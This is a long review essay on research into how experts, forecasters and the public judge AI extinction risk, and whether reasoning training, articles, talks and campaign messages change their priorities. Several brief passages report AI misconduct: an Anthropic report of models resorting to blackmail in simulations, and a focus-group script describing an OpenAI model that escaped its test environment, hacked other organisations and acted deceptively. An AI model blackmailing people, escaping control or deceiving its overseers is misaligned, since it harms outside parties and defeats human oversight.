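The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a separate panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, agriculture scores 9 and the rise of humans scores 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the change among people who answered both times. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the rise among experts, from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters also expected AI that beats most professionals at nearly all desk work slightly sooner than experts did, with a median date of 2047 against 2050. Superforecasters seem to have noticed that they had underestimated AI and corrected for it.

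The next survey, in May and June, covered disasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%. On this question, the people with the best forecasting records were the most worried. But an event that kills 50 people is far less severe than extinction, and most panel members who expected one were thinking of things like cyberattacks or errors in power grids and other critical systems.

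The experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median estimate was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, but 10% if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. In the rapid scenario, the total risk from all causes was put at 15%.

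Superforecasters were also the most hopeful. About 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. People can expect a technology to cause deaths and still be glad to have it, as most are with cars, which kill more than a million people a year. The public's median of 35% for an accident that kills 50 people is harder to reconcile with the YouGov survey, in which most Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Some of them may have expected this to happen after 2050, but it seems more likely that many people call something "somewhat likely" when they think its probability is well below 50%.

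## Whether teaching people to reason changes their priorities

If reflective people worry more about extinction, the cause might be their upbringing, their friends or what they read. To test the effect of better reasoning, researchers have to teach it to people picked at random and compare them with people who weren't taught. In early 2023, Coleman and colleagues ran one experiment that did this and another that tried to shift people's thinking about extinction without teaching them to reason. Both used American adults recruited online.

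### A short course and a doomed city

An experiment randomly assigned 568 people to take a 10-to-15-minute course in expected value or not. The course taught people to estimate how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, and to multiply the two. In one example, a volcano was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands of people if nobody prepared, and the possible harm was large enough to justify preparing. Those who took the course then tried three practice problems and received feedback, and 85.4% got at least two right. The researchers told them to apply what they had learned to the rest of the survey.

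Both groups then estimated the chance of extinction this century and gave their required likelihood. They also rated how they would divide resources between reducing extinction risk and other issues, such as healthcare and homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour reducing the risk).

The experiment without a lesson had 1,000 participants. One group first imagined a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million people, and said how probable it would have to be before reducing it became society's highest priority. Both groups then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone on Earth. The researchers expected that people who had just thought about the city would see how much more was at stake in human extinction.

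| | No course | Course | No city question | City question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of extinction | 12% | 5% | not reported | not reported |
| Median required likelihood | 22% | 20% | 20% | 9.5% |
| Required likelihood was above their own estimate | 60.9% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 62.7% |
| Average priority (−3 to +3) | −0.68 | −0.69 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The course had no detectable effect on priorities or required likelihoods. If the two groups were about equal in size, the result rules out a rise in priority of more than about a quarter of a point. The course lowered people's estimates of the chance of extinction, so more of them gave numbers implying that extinction was too unlikely to come first. The researchers had expected the opposite. The city question more than halved the required likelihood, but priority rose only slightly, and that rise could easily be due to chance.

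### Where the chain breaks

Marcus is a hypothetical respondent whose answers are close to the typical ones. Without the course, he would put the chance of extinction at 12%, say it would have to be 22% for extinction to take priority, and lean slightly towards healthcare. With the course, he solves the practice problems and puts the chance at 5%, which still means 400 million expected deaths, far more than a volcano would cause. But he says the chance would have to be 20% for extinction to take priority, and he still leans slightly towards healthcare. He has learned to calculate expected deaths, but the result doesn't affect the likelihood he requires.

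This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the value of spending money on a risk depends on how much of the risk it removes. If Marcus thinks the world could remove only one part in 10,000 of a 5% risk, the effort would save 40,000 lives in expectation, and a good health programme might do better. About two thirds of the people in this experiment agreed that society could meaningfully reduce the risk this century, and the rest were unsure or disagreed.

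It is harder to explain why the priority Marcus gave the danger didn't fall when his estimate dropped from 12% to 5%. On an expected value calculation, that drop makes the danger less than half as important, if nothing else changes. The probability seems to have had little to do with his priority.

In the city experiment, suppose Marcus thinks extinction has a 15% chance of happening. Without the city question, he would require a 20% chance before putting extinction first, so his estimate would be too low. With it, he first says that the risk to the city would have to reach 25%. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so if he cared about all lives equally, he would require about 0.003% for the world. He writes 10%. That is below his own estimate of 15%, so by his own account extinction should come before everything else. But he rates it against healthcare just as he would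 have without the city question. Here the effect stops one step later, between the required likelihood and the priority.

Marcus may not have changed his mind. He would feel silly saying 20% for the whole planet after saying 25% for one city, so he writes a smaller number. The survey also asked for his own estimate only after he had rated his priorities, so nothing prompted him to notice that extinction had passed his test.

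The city experiment is weaker evidence of a break than it appears. The question moved about 12% of people past their own required likelihood. If each of them had raised their priority by one point, the average would have risen by 0.12. The actual rise was 0.10, which is too small for the experiment to distinguish from zero.

### Why priorities stayed put

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known how to apply the course to extinction. They can't simply have forgotten it, since they had just finished it and had been told to use it. Estimating the required likelihood is harder than multiplying a probability by a number of deaths, because people have to work backwards from the value of everything else society could do. The course apparently gave them little help with that.

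The course may also have had nothing to add for some people because they already reasoned in terms of expected value, but this doesn't fit the typical answers well. Someone who multiplied probabilities by deaths would require a 22% chance of everyone dying only if they strongly doubted that anything could be done.

The researchers also think people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but the two untrained groups give a reason to doubt this. They came from the same recruitment site two months apart and used the same scale, but one leaned towards reducing extinction risk (0.54) and the other leaned away from it (−0.68). This 1.2-point gap is far larger than any effect of the course or the city. In the city experiment, people rated their priorities just after reading about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, which may have made them more alarmed. People whose answers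 depend this much on the questionnaire probably don't have firm priorities. In experiments by Schubert and his co-authors, a reminder about the long term also roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, though they were judging how bad extinction would be, not how much priority to give it.

If many people care more about relieving present suffering than about protecting the future, a course in multiplication won't change that, because it doesn't teach values. But extinction this century would kill people alive today, so ignoring future generations isn't enough to justify a required likelihood of 20%. Someone who sets the bar that high would also have to think that treating the sick matters more than preventing deaths that may never happen, or doubt that prevention works.

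Estimates may have fallen because people were thinking better, as Pinker would expect, or simply because the course's examples of unlikely dangers made small numbers seem like more natural answers. The Forecasting Research Institute got a much larger fall when it showed people examples of very small probabilities and asked for odds. The survey had also named nuclear war, asteroids, AI and engineered pandemics as possible causes of extinction, which may have pushed the untrained group's estimate above the 5% that other American samples gave.

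The main limitation is that 15 minutes is very little time to make someone more rational. Neither experiment followed up with participants, so a slow change of mind would have gone unnoticed. The participants were also paid volunteers, and AI has become a much more prominent public worry since 2023.

### Whether longer training lasts

Psychologists have had more success with longer training, though they have tested it on other topics. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested two detective games made for American intelligence analysts. Players made judgments that were prone to bias, and after each level they learned how biased they had been and practised doing better. Each game took about an hour. Other participants watched a half-hour video about the same biases.

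The first game covered confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that supports one's existing views), the belief that one is less biased than other people, and attributing people's behaviour to their character when their situation explains it. The second covered three more errors and taught the rule that most students broke in the Linda problem. The table gives the overall reduction in bias as an effect size, which is the number of standard deviations by which people improved.

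| Training | Straight after | Later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 1.68 | 1.11 | 8 weeks |
| First video | 0.69 | 0.66 | 8 weeks |
| Second game | 1.74 | 1.16 | 12 weeks |
| Second video | 1.75 | 1.07 | 12 weeks |

These are large effects, and they carried over to some kinds of problem that the first game hadn't taught. The reduction in confirmation bias on those problems was 0.79 straight after the game and still 0.65 eight weeks later. But everyone either played a game or watched a video, so there was no untrained group to show how much people would have improved just from taking similar tests three times. Neither game covered scope neglect, the bias that matters most to the argument about extinction.

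Knowing that they are being tested also reminds people to be careful. Daniel Kahneman doubted that trained people would use the rules they had learned without such a reminder, saying that for most people, "in the heat of argument, the rules go out the window" (quoted in Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024, *Rewiring decision-making*).

The same three researchers had tested this with 290 business students in Paris in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). The students played the first game and, in an apparently unrelated class, decided whether a motor racing team should enter a race. The case was a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. One graph showed engine failures at different temperatures and suggested no clear pattern. Students had to compare it with a second graph, of races without failures, to see that the engine was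 almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

Of the students who hadn't yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had. So the game seems to have changed the decision of about one student in seven. The abstract says that trained students were 29% less likely to race, but these percentages give 19%. On average, the trained students made this choice 18 days after the training. Those who had played six or seven weeks earlier raced slightly more often than those who had played within 11 days (63.2% against 56.8%), but the difference could be due to chance.

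The students had picked their own training dates, so the more careful ones may have trained earlier, and the trained group scored a little higher on cognitive reflection. The effect remained when Sellier and colleagues controlled for those scores and for grades. It also remained when they compared only students who had played within a day of the class, though there were only 50 of them.

This is close to what Yudkowsky hopes for, because training helped people notice a danger they would otherwise have missed. But the second graph showed that danger, and no such graph exists for a speculative risk, so less biased people could become either more worried or less. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, about professionals who assess wars, floods and pandemics for a European government. Confirmation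 bias can make an analyst's estimate too high or too low, depending on what the analyst initially believed. A 40-minute session reduced the bias in both analysts and students when the researchers tested them straight afterwards. The tests didn't show whether the analysts' estimates of national risks would go up or down.

A whole university course may do more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students who took a semester of critical thinking with 284 who took other philosophy classes. The critical thinking students learned simple rules, such as not to infer a cause from a correlation, and practised spotting where they applied. Sixteen months later, they still did better than the other students on four of the five rules, with effect sizes from 0.83 to 1.06. One rule was to compare any plan with the best alternative use of the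 same resources, which is what people have to do when weighing spending on preventing extinction against spending on hospitals. However, students had chosen their own classes, and only 28 of the 113 answered the final survey. Its questions had the same format as the earlier tests, and one of the researchers had taught the course.

Typical results are much more modest. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. The average effect size was 0.26, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Every trial's methods had a high or unclear risk of bias, and it remains uncertain whether the learning carries over to life outside the classroom. An article about the review, *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, adds that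 games did better than lectures and that overconfidence responded well to feedback, but that confirmation bias hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with the detective game's success.

In an earlier review, *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) found only 12 papers that had tested people at least two weeks after training to reduce cognitive bias. Only one of these had tested whether people made better decisions in a realistic setting outside the training. The reviewers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that such training substantially helps people in real life.

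### CFAR's guests a year later

CFAR should have had a better chance than most of changing people's priorities, since its workshop participants spent several days with people who cared about existential risk. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* reports on a survey that CFAR gave to 196 participants shortly before their workshops. About a year later, 135 of them answered it again.

Participants in the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) workshop said they had become better at planning and finishing projects (an effect size of 0.45), more satisfied with their work (0.36), more conscientious (0.24) and slightly happier (0.19). Their incomes and working hours did not change detectably. Conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 a year at their age, so aging can't explain much of that increase. But most of the answers were self-reports, and participants had learned at the workshop which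 answers were desirable. Some may also have signed up at a low point and would have recovered anyway. CFAR had no control group, because that would have required making people who wanted to attend wait a year.

The survey included questions meant to detect four reasoning errors. For three of them, the questions didn't detect the error even before the workshop, so they couldn't show an improvement. The fourth was tested with a puzzle: Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to know. The share who answered correctly rose from 34% before the workshop to 43% afterwards, but with about 60 people answering each time, the true change could have been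 anything from a fall of eight percentage points to a rise of 26.

CFAR also hoped to help its guests form more accurate beliefs and have a better effect on the world, but the study didn't focus on either goal. It therefore can't show whether guests came to give existential risk a higher priority, let alone whether better reasoning was the cause.

### What a fair test would need

The long courses changed how people reason, but nobody asked the students about extinction. Coleman and colleagues did ask their participants, but after a lesson too short to show how a lasting improvement in reasoning would affect their answers. A fair test would ask students about extinction after a long course.

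A university could hold a lottery for places on a popular reasoning course and give the losers an equally demanding course on something else. The teachers would never mention existential risk, just as the teachers in Yudkowsky's imagined experiment would never mention religion. Months later, a separate team would survey both groups without telling them that the survey was connected to the course, much as the business students in Paris didn't know that the race was a test. The team would first have to use unfamiliar problems to check that the course had improved students' reasoning. If it hadn't, finding no change in priorities wouldn't be evidence about the effect of better reasoning.

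The survey should ask for the likelihood of extinction both as a percentage and as odds, and have people rank its prevention against hospitals and schools. It should also include a real choice, such as how to split $50 between a medical charity and one that works to prevent pandemics. If Kahan is right, some groups could become more worried and others less while the average stayed the same, so the researchers would need to record people's politics and opinions before the course began.

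Someone who has learned to weigh evidence but knows nothing about engineered viruses has little reason to change their estimate of the risk. Half of the trained group and half of the untrained group could therefore read a briefing with the best arguments on both sides. If the briefing affected the two groups differently, the training would probably be the reason.

A cheaper first step would be to add questions about extinction to a short online lesson. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes one that raises scores on a cognitive reflection test. People answer three trick questions, learn why their answers were wrong and write down what they have learned. But the lesson ends by telling them to rely on reflection in the next task, so their answers about extinction would only show what they think just after being reminded to be careful.

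The full test would need many participants, especially if the training were weak. Suppose a course improves reasoning by 0.26 standard deviations, the average in the review, and each standard deviation of reasoning raises the priority people give to preventing extinction by 0.2 standard deviations. Priority would then rise by 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.05 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 5,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the course improved reasoning by a full standard deviation, they would need about 390 in each group. But if the response rate for the final survey were as low as in the critical thinking study, they would have to start with about 1,600 in each group to end up with 390.

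## Whether arguments and messages change people's minds

Yudkowsky's imagined course would have taught people to reason without mentioning the conclusion he cared about. Most people who want the public to worry about extinction argue directly that it might happen. If the public neglects the danger mainly because few people have heard the argument, a good article might raise concern more than a semester of critical thinking would.

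Experiments with articles, talks and slogans, nearly all of them about AI, can show whether arguments can change people's opinions about extinction. But a persuasive article doesn't necessarily make its readers more rational, because bad arguments persuade people too.

### A few minutes of reading

Campaigners ran some of the first tests. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, tested media items on Americans and Dutch people. *Paper Summary* concludes that these items can raise awareness of the danger from AI, and reports that people trust mainstream news more than YouTube channels. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson describes a pilot study with 100 participants, in which short explainers increased concern about AI and support for regulating it. Wilson considers a mass movement essential to making AI safe, so the result needed checking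 on a larger scale by people with less at stake.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American. They tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as spreading false news. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a few lines of text. Others saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

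The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of that size would result if about a quarter of readers moved up one point and the rest didn't change their ratings. Participants rated how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so part of the rise may come from people who now accept that AI could cause it but still don't expect it to.

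Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading about existential risk distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. In the third and largest, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, of which three or four would look significant by chance if all were false. After they corrected for this, the 0.42-point difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

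Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal if they did happen. It is hard to believe that people consider a catastrophe for humanity no worse than a flood of misinformation. The ten-point scale may partly explain the result, since it leaves little room above a problem that already scores highly, but scope neglect would produce the same pattern.

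In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people seven or eight pages to read, mainly to test whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' opinions. Doing so made little or no difference. They also gave a "doomsday" packet to a group of Americans with no background in computing, 97 of whom passed a comprehension test. The packet contained extracts from an overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology, and a report by Anthropic on AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulations.

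These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society, which they were asked about in the same words before and after reading. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. The readers also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, but the researchers had changed those questions. For example, they first asked how far testing could eliminate flaws, and afterwards asked how far it could prevent anyone from using a system for harmful purposes. People might well give a lower answer to the second question whatever they had read.

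Changing the questions may also have hidden an effect on the fear of losing control of AI. Hou and colleagues call this result inconclusive because the doomsday readers' average agreement fell by 0.14 points. But the statements shown after the reading were more extreme, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Among people who had read neutral texts, agreement fell by between 0.29 and 0.75 points. The doomsday readers ended up more worried about losing control than these readers, though the researchers didn't test this difference.

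### An evening at Harvard

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Soares gave a 13-minute talk about the book at Harvard on 11 March 2026. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better placed to understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions afterward.

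*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes an event that about 180 people attended, 89 of whom answered the same short survey before and after. They estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power by choosing one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, counting each answer as the midpoint of its range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer again. The table divides the respondents by how much they said they had already heard about the subject, leaving out one person who had heard nothing.

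| Heard before | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

People who go to an evening talk about a book with that title aren't typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates who answered the same question in 2024. Forty people who completed the first survey had no matching answer to the second. If unimpressed people were more likely to leave early, the true rise was smaller than the one measured. Some who stayed may also have felt obliged to give the answer Soares wanted, although the survey was anonymous. Soares and the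 moderator wrote the study, and Soares had also co-written the book.

The survey had no control group, but few people would change their estimate by 12 points in an hour for no reason, so the event probably caused most of the change. A second audience, with Pinker giving the talk and taking the questions, would have been more useful than a control group for finding out why. Newcomers might have moved just as far in the other direction. The survey shows that people who know little about the subject are easy to persuade, but it doesn't show that the arguments are good.

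The responses of the ten self-described experts could support either side. Their initial estimates were similar to everyone else's, so they had room to rise. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments. The experts may also have already heard all the arguments, and so had no reason to change their estimates. Only two of the ten changed their answers, so this is weak evidence. The forecasting tournament is better evidence that well-informed people are hard to persuade, since months of argument barely changed the estimates on either side.

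Newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than any other group's. Kestin and Soares interpret the general rise in confidence as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. They may have, but an hour spent mostly with one side's leading advocate is a poor reason to feel more confident, and people already tend to be overconfident.

The estimates were also conditional on AI companies proceeding largely unimpeded, so someone who expected governments to step in could answer 70% and still be fairly hopeful. The share who strongly agreed with making AI risk a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, but nobody in the hall had to say what should become a lower priority as a result.

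### Why some people disagree

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning organisation, published the statement about priorities that the Harvard audience judged. Hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed the one-sentence statement, which lists the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an early poll of Americans, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

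Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked another 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why. It then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
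| Humans will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Some of these people seem to have made a factual mistake, such as thinking that a program can only do what its programmers tell it, or that AI is harmless because it has no feelings or no body. But such reasons add up to less than 15%, so correcting these mistakes would persuade only a minority of those who disagreed. The most common reason was about priorities, which Coleman's experiments also hardly changed. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43.3% against 27.8%), and many who gave it mentioned climate change.

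The wording of the statement probably reduced support for it. "Alongside" can mean "as serious as" or "on the same list as", and many people objected to the first meaning. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities warns that comparing AI with other well-known dangers might provoke a backlash. The survey can't show whether this happened, because every respondent saw the same wording. Someone who rejects the comparison may still be worried about AI and want laws to control it.

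Among those who thought AI was not yet a threat, one person complained that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. Another had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". The second objection is Pinker's argument from false alarms, which has some merit. The complaint about Siri was a stronger argument in 2023 than it is now. Rethink Priorities adds that people often don't know why they hold an opinion and make up a reason when asked, so answering the stated objection may not change their minds.

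### What people say they would act on

Several groups have tested which messages are most likely to get people to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 American adults (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

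Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against each other without measuring how much any of them persuades. A message about extinction could be quite persuasive and still rank below one about jobs. Nobody in the study signed or wrote anything, so it also didn't measure whether the messages lead to political action. In the researchers' focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely saw the issue as a reason for political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

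Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* is a funding proposal for experiments in Britain and the United States, with eight groups of participants in each. A British trial by the group followed in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, describes it as a randomised trial in which 3,467 adults read about harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index measures each harm relative to the most motivating one, in which case a score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14% of people would act.

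By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is one of the few cases in which researchers recorded something people did. But the essay gives only the total, so we can't tell whether people who read about extinction signed less often than those who read about water and electricity.

The essay compares two real-world campaigns. PauseAI, which campaigns on the risk of extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is a little unfair, because signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest, and the people in Pennsylvania had a single building to oppose and a local authority that could refuse it. Coleman's respondents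 thought that ordinary citizens could do little about extinction. If they are right, it makes sense to put one's effort into opposing the data centre.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that existential risk did poorly mainly for psychological reasons. They say people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they are inferring this from research on other subjects.

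Their own results count against the first explanation. Weapons of mass destruction remind people of death as much as a hostile AI does, but messages about them did better. Messages about children did better still, and people in the focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. People were evidently willing to think about death when they could picture who would die and how. The third explanation fits these results better.

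*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which the most compelling of several stories was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was invented and set in the future, while the others came from news reports. A vivid story can be compelling without being true, which may help campaigners but is also what Pinker complains about.

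A message can be both vivid and true if it describes a real incident. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans and tracked their reactions. The first script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of the "Hugging Face incident", in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked other organisations and behaved deceptively. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the danger of catastrophe seemed like conjecture in the first round but real in the second. Most participants had not known about the incident,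 and many were horrified.

Focus groups are small and this one had no control group, so the size of the effect is unknown. The researchers also changed other parts of the script between rounds. Still, a reasonable person should be persuaded more by the incident than by the warnings. The incident is evidence that an AI system can escape its makers' control, though not that one could kill everyone, and people can accept that evidence without trusting an executive.

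Engagious also found that people supported six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hope to use this kind of support. They suggest that anger about chatbots and children could lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against larger dangers. They concede that the anger could just as well lead only to age limits on chatbots. If their plan worked, governments would reduce the risk of extinction without the public caring any more about it.

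### Fear and the offer of a remedy

Some people who study climate communication think that constant talk of doom produces guilt, denial and loss of interest. A warning about extinction seems especially likely to do this if it doesn't suggest anything people can do. An Oxford master's student tested part of this idea on 1,200 Americans, as Johanna explains in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Three groups each read a different article on how AI might cause a catastrophe. One article covered only the danger, another emphasised promising work on reducing it, and the third moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of them.

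The frightening article raised people's ratings of the risk most. The share who called the existential risk "extremely low" fell to a third of the control group's share, and the share who called it "extremely high" rose from 2% to 9%. Fear without a remedy generally didn't make people dismiss the danger, which is evidence against the idea that they were pushing away thoughts of death. The fear did make the article seem less credible, which weakened its effect.

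All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough that they could be due to chance. People were more likely to want regulation if they felt more afraid or if they thought regulation would work, and thinking it would work seemed to matter more. The frightening article had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less supportive of a pause. Readers of either the frightening or the hopeful article were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would read or talk about the subject in the next six months.

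Johanna asks readers to treat these results with caution because the study tested many things without firm predictions. It also used only one article for each emotion, so any other difference between the articles could explain the results. The frightening article offered no remedy, but the survey then suggested two by asking about an agency and a pause. Someone who reads a frightening article at home gets no such prompt and may just move on to something else.

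### What remains a month later

The doomsday readers and the Harvard audience gave their second set of answers within minutes of the warning, and Hoes and Gilardi reported no later follow-up either. Some of the measured change is probably a passing mood. When psychologists retested people months after training them to avoid bias, the improvement had usually shrunk. A change of opinion after five headlines is unlikely to last longer than a skill practised for an hour.

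Internet searches give a rough idea of how long public interest lasts. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Trippenbach and colleagues show that the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on these searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when news of a teenager's suicide set off a much larger wave of interest in AI and suicide. But searches can miss people who have already made up their minds about extinction, since they have no need to look it up.

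Surveys of whole populations are no clearer. In a comment on Johanna's post, a member of the Existential Risk Observatory says it measured public awareness at 7% in early 2023 and 12% by the middle of that year, a period of heavy news coverage. For later years, two accounts cite the Seismic Foundation but disagree. The essay on the British trial reports that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for the foundation, say it held steady at around 60%. The polls probably asked different questions. Both accounts also predate the warnings of September 2026.

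Lasting changes in priority are even harder to find. Participants in these studies estimated how likely a catastrophe was, rated how much they agreed with a statement, or said which of several messages about AI they preferred. None of the published results shows whether readers would put preventing extinction ahead of hospitals or schools a month later, or give money to it. Ruth, the hypothetical nurse, would have counted as a success in most of these experiments because she raised her estimate fivefold after one article, even though she did nothing new.

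According to the essay on the British trial, three people at the campaign group ControlAI used the message about extinction to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures in public. There was no comparison group, and a politician risks much less by backing a measure in public than by voting against the party line. But ControlAI spoke to people who could do something about the danger and told them what to do, whereas most participants in the experiments only had a survey to fill in.

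## What books about existential risk have changed

Survey experiments count every reader equally, but a book can matter because of one reader who controls a budget or sits in a legislature, and writers on extinction have had several such readers. Their influence is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the book. The evidence is mostly timing, what the readers later said, and whether the result resembled what the author had asked for.

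### Schell and the nuclear freeze

In February 1982, *The New Yorker* published three long articles by the journalist Jonathan Schell, which came out that spring as the book *The Fate of the Earth*. Schell argued that a full-scale nuclear war might damage the environment so badly that nobody would survive. He admitted this was uncertain, but thought people had no right to gamble with human extinction. The book spent several weeks on the New York Times bestseller list. According to Global Governance Forum's *Jonathan Schell*, Senator Alan Cranston of California accepted that all-out war could end the human race, but called the thesis unprovable.

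A campaign was already under way for a nuclear freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, had drafted the proposal in 1980, and voters in part of western Massachusetts backed it that November, more than a year before Schell's articles.

Schell may well have enlarged the movement, though he didn't start it. When he died in 2014, the environmental writer Bill McKibben said that the essay had "played an outsized role" in catalysing the freeze movement (Library of America's *Martin J. Sherwin* quotes the remark). McKibben may have been generous, since he was paying tribute to a former colleague at *The New Yorker*. Americans also had other reasons to be frightened in 1982, because the Reagan administration was expanding the nuclear arsenal and some of its officials talked about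 surviving a nuclear war.

In *Remembering June 12*, Schell (2007) wrote that the nuclear freeze movement peaked with the huge demonstration in New York in June 1982 and then lost influence. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 that August. It passed a weaker one in May 1983, but the Senate did not, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever froze its arsenal.

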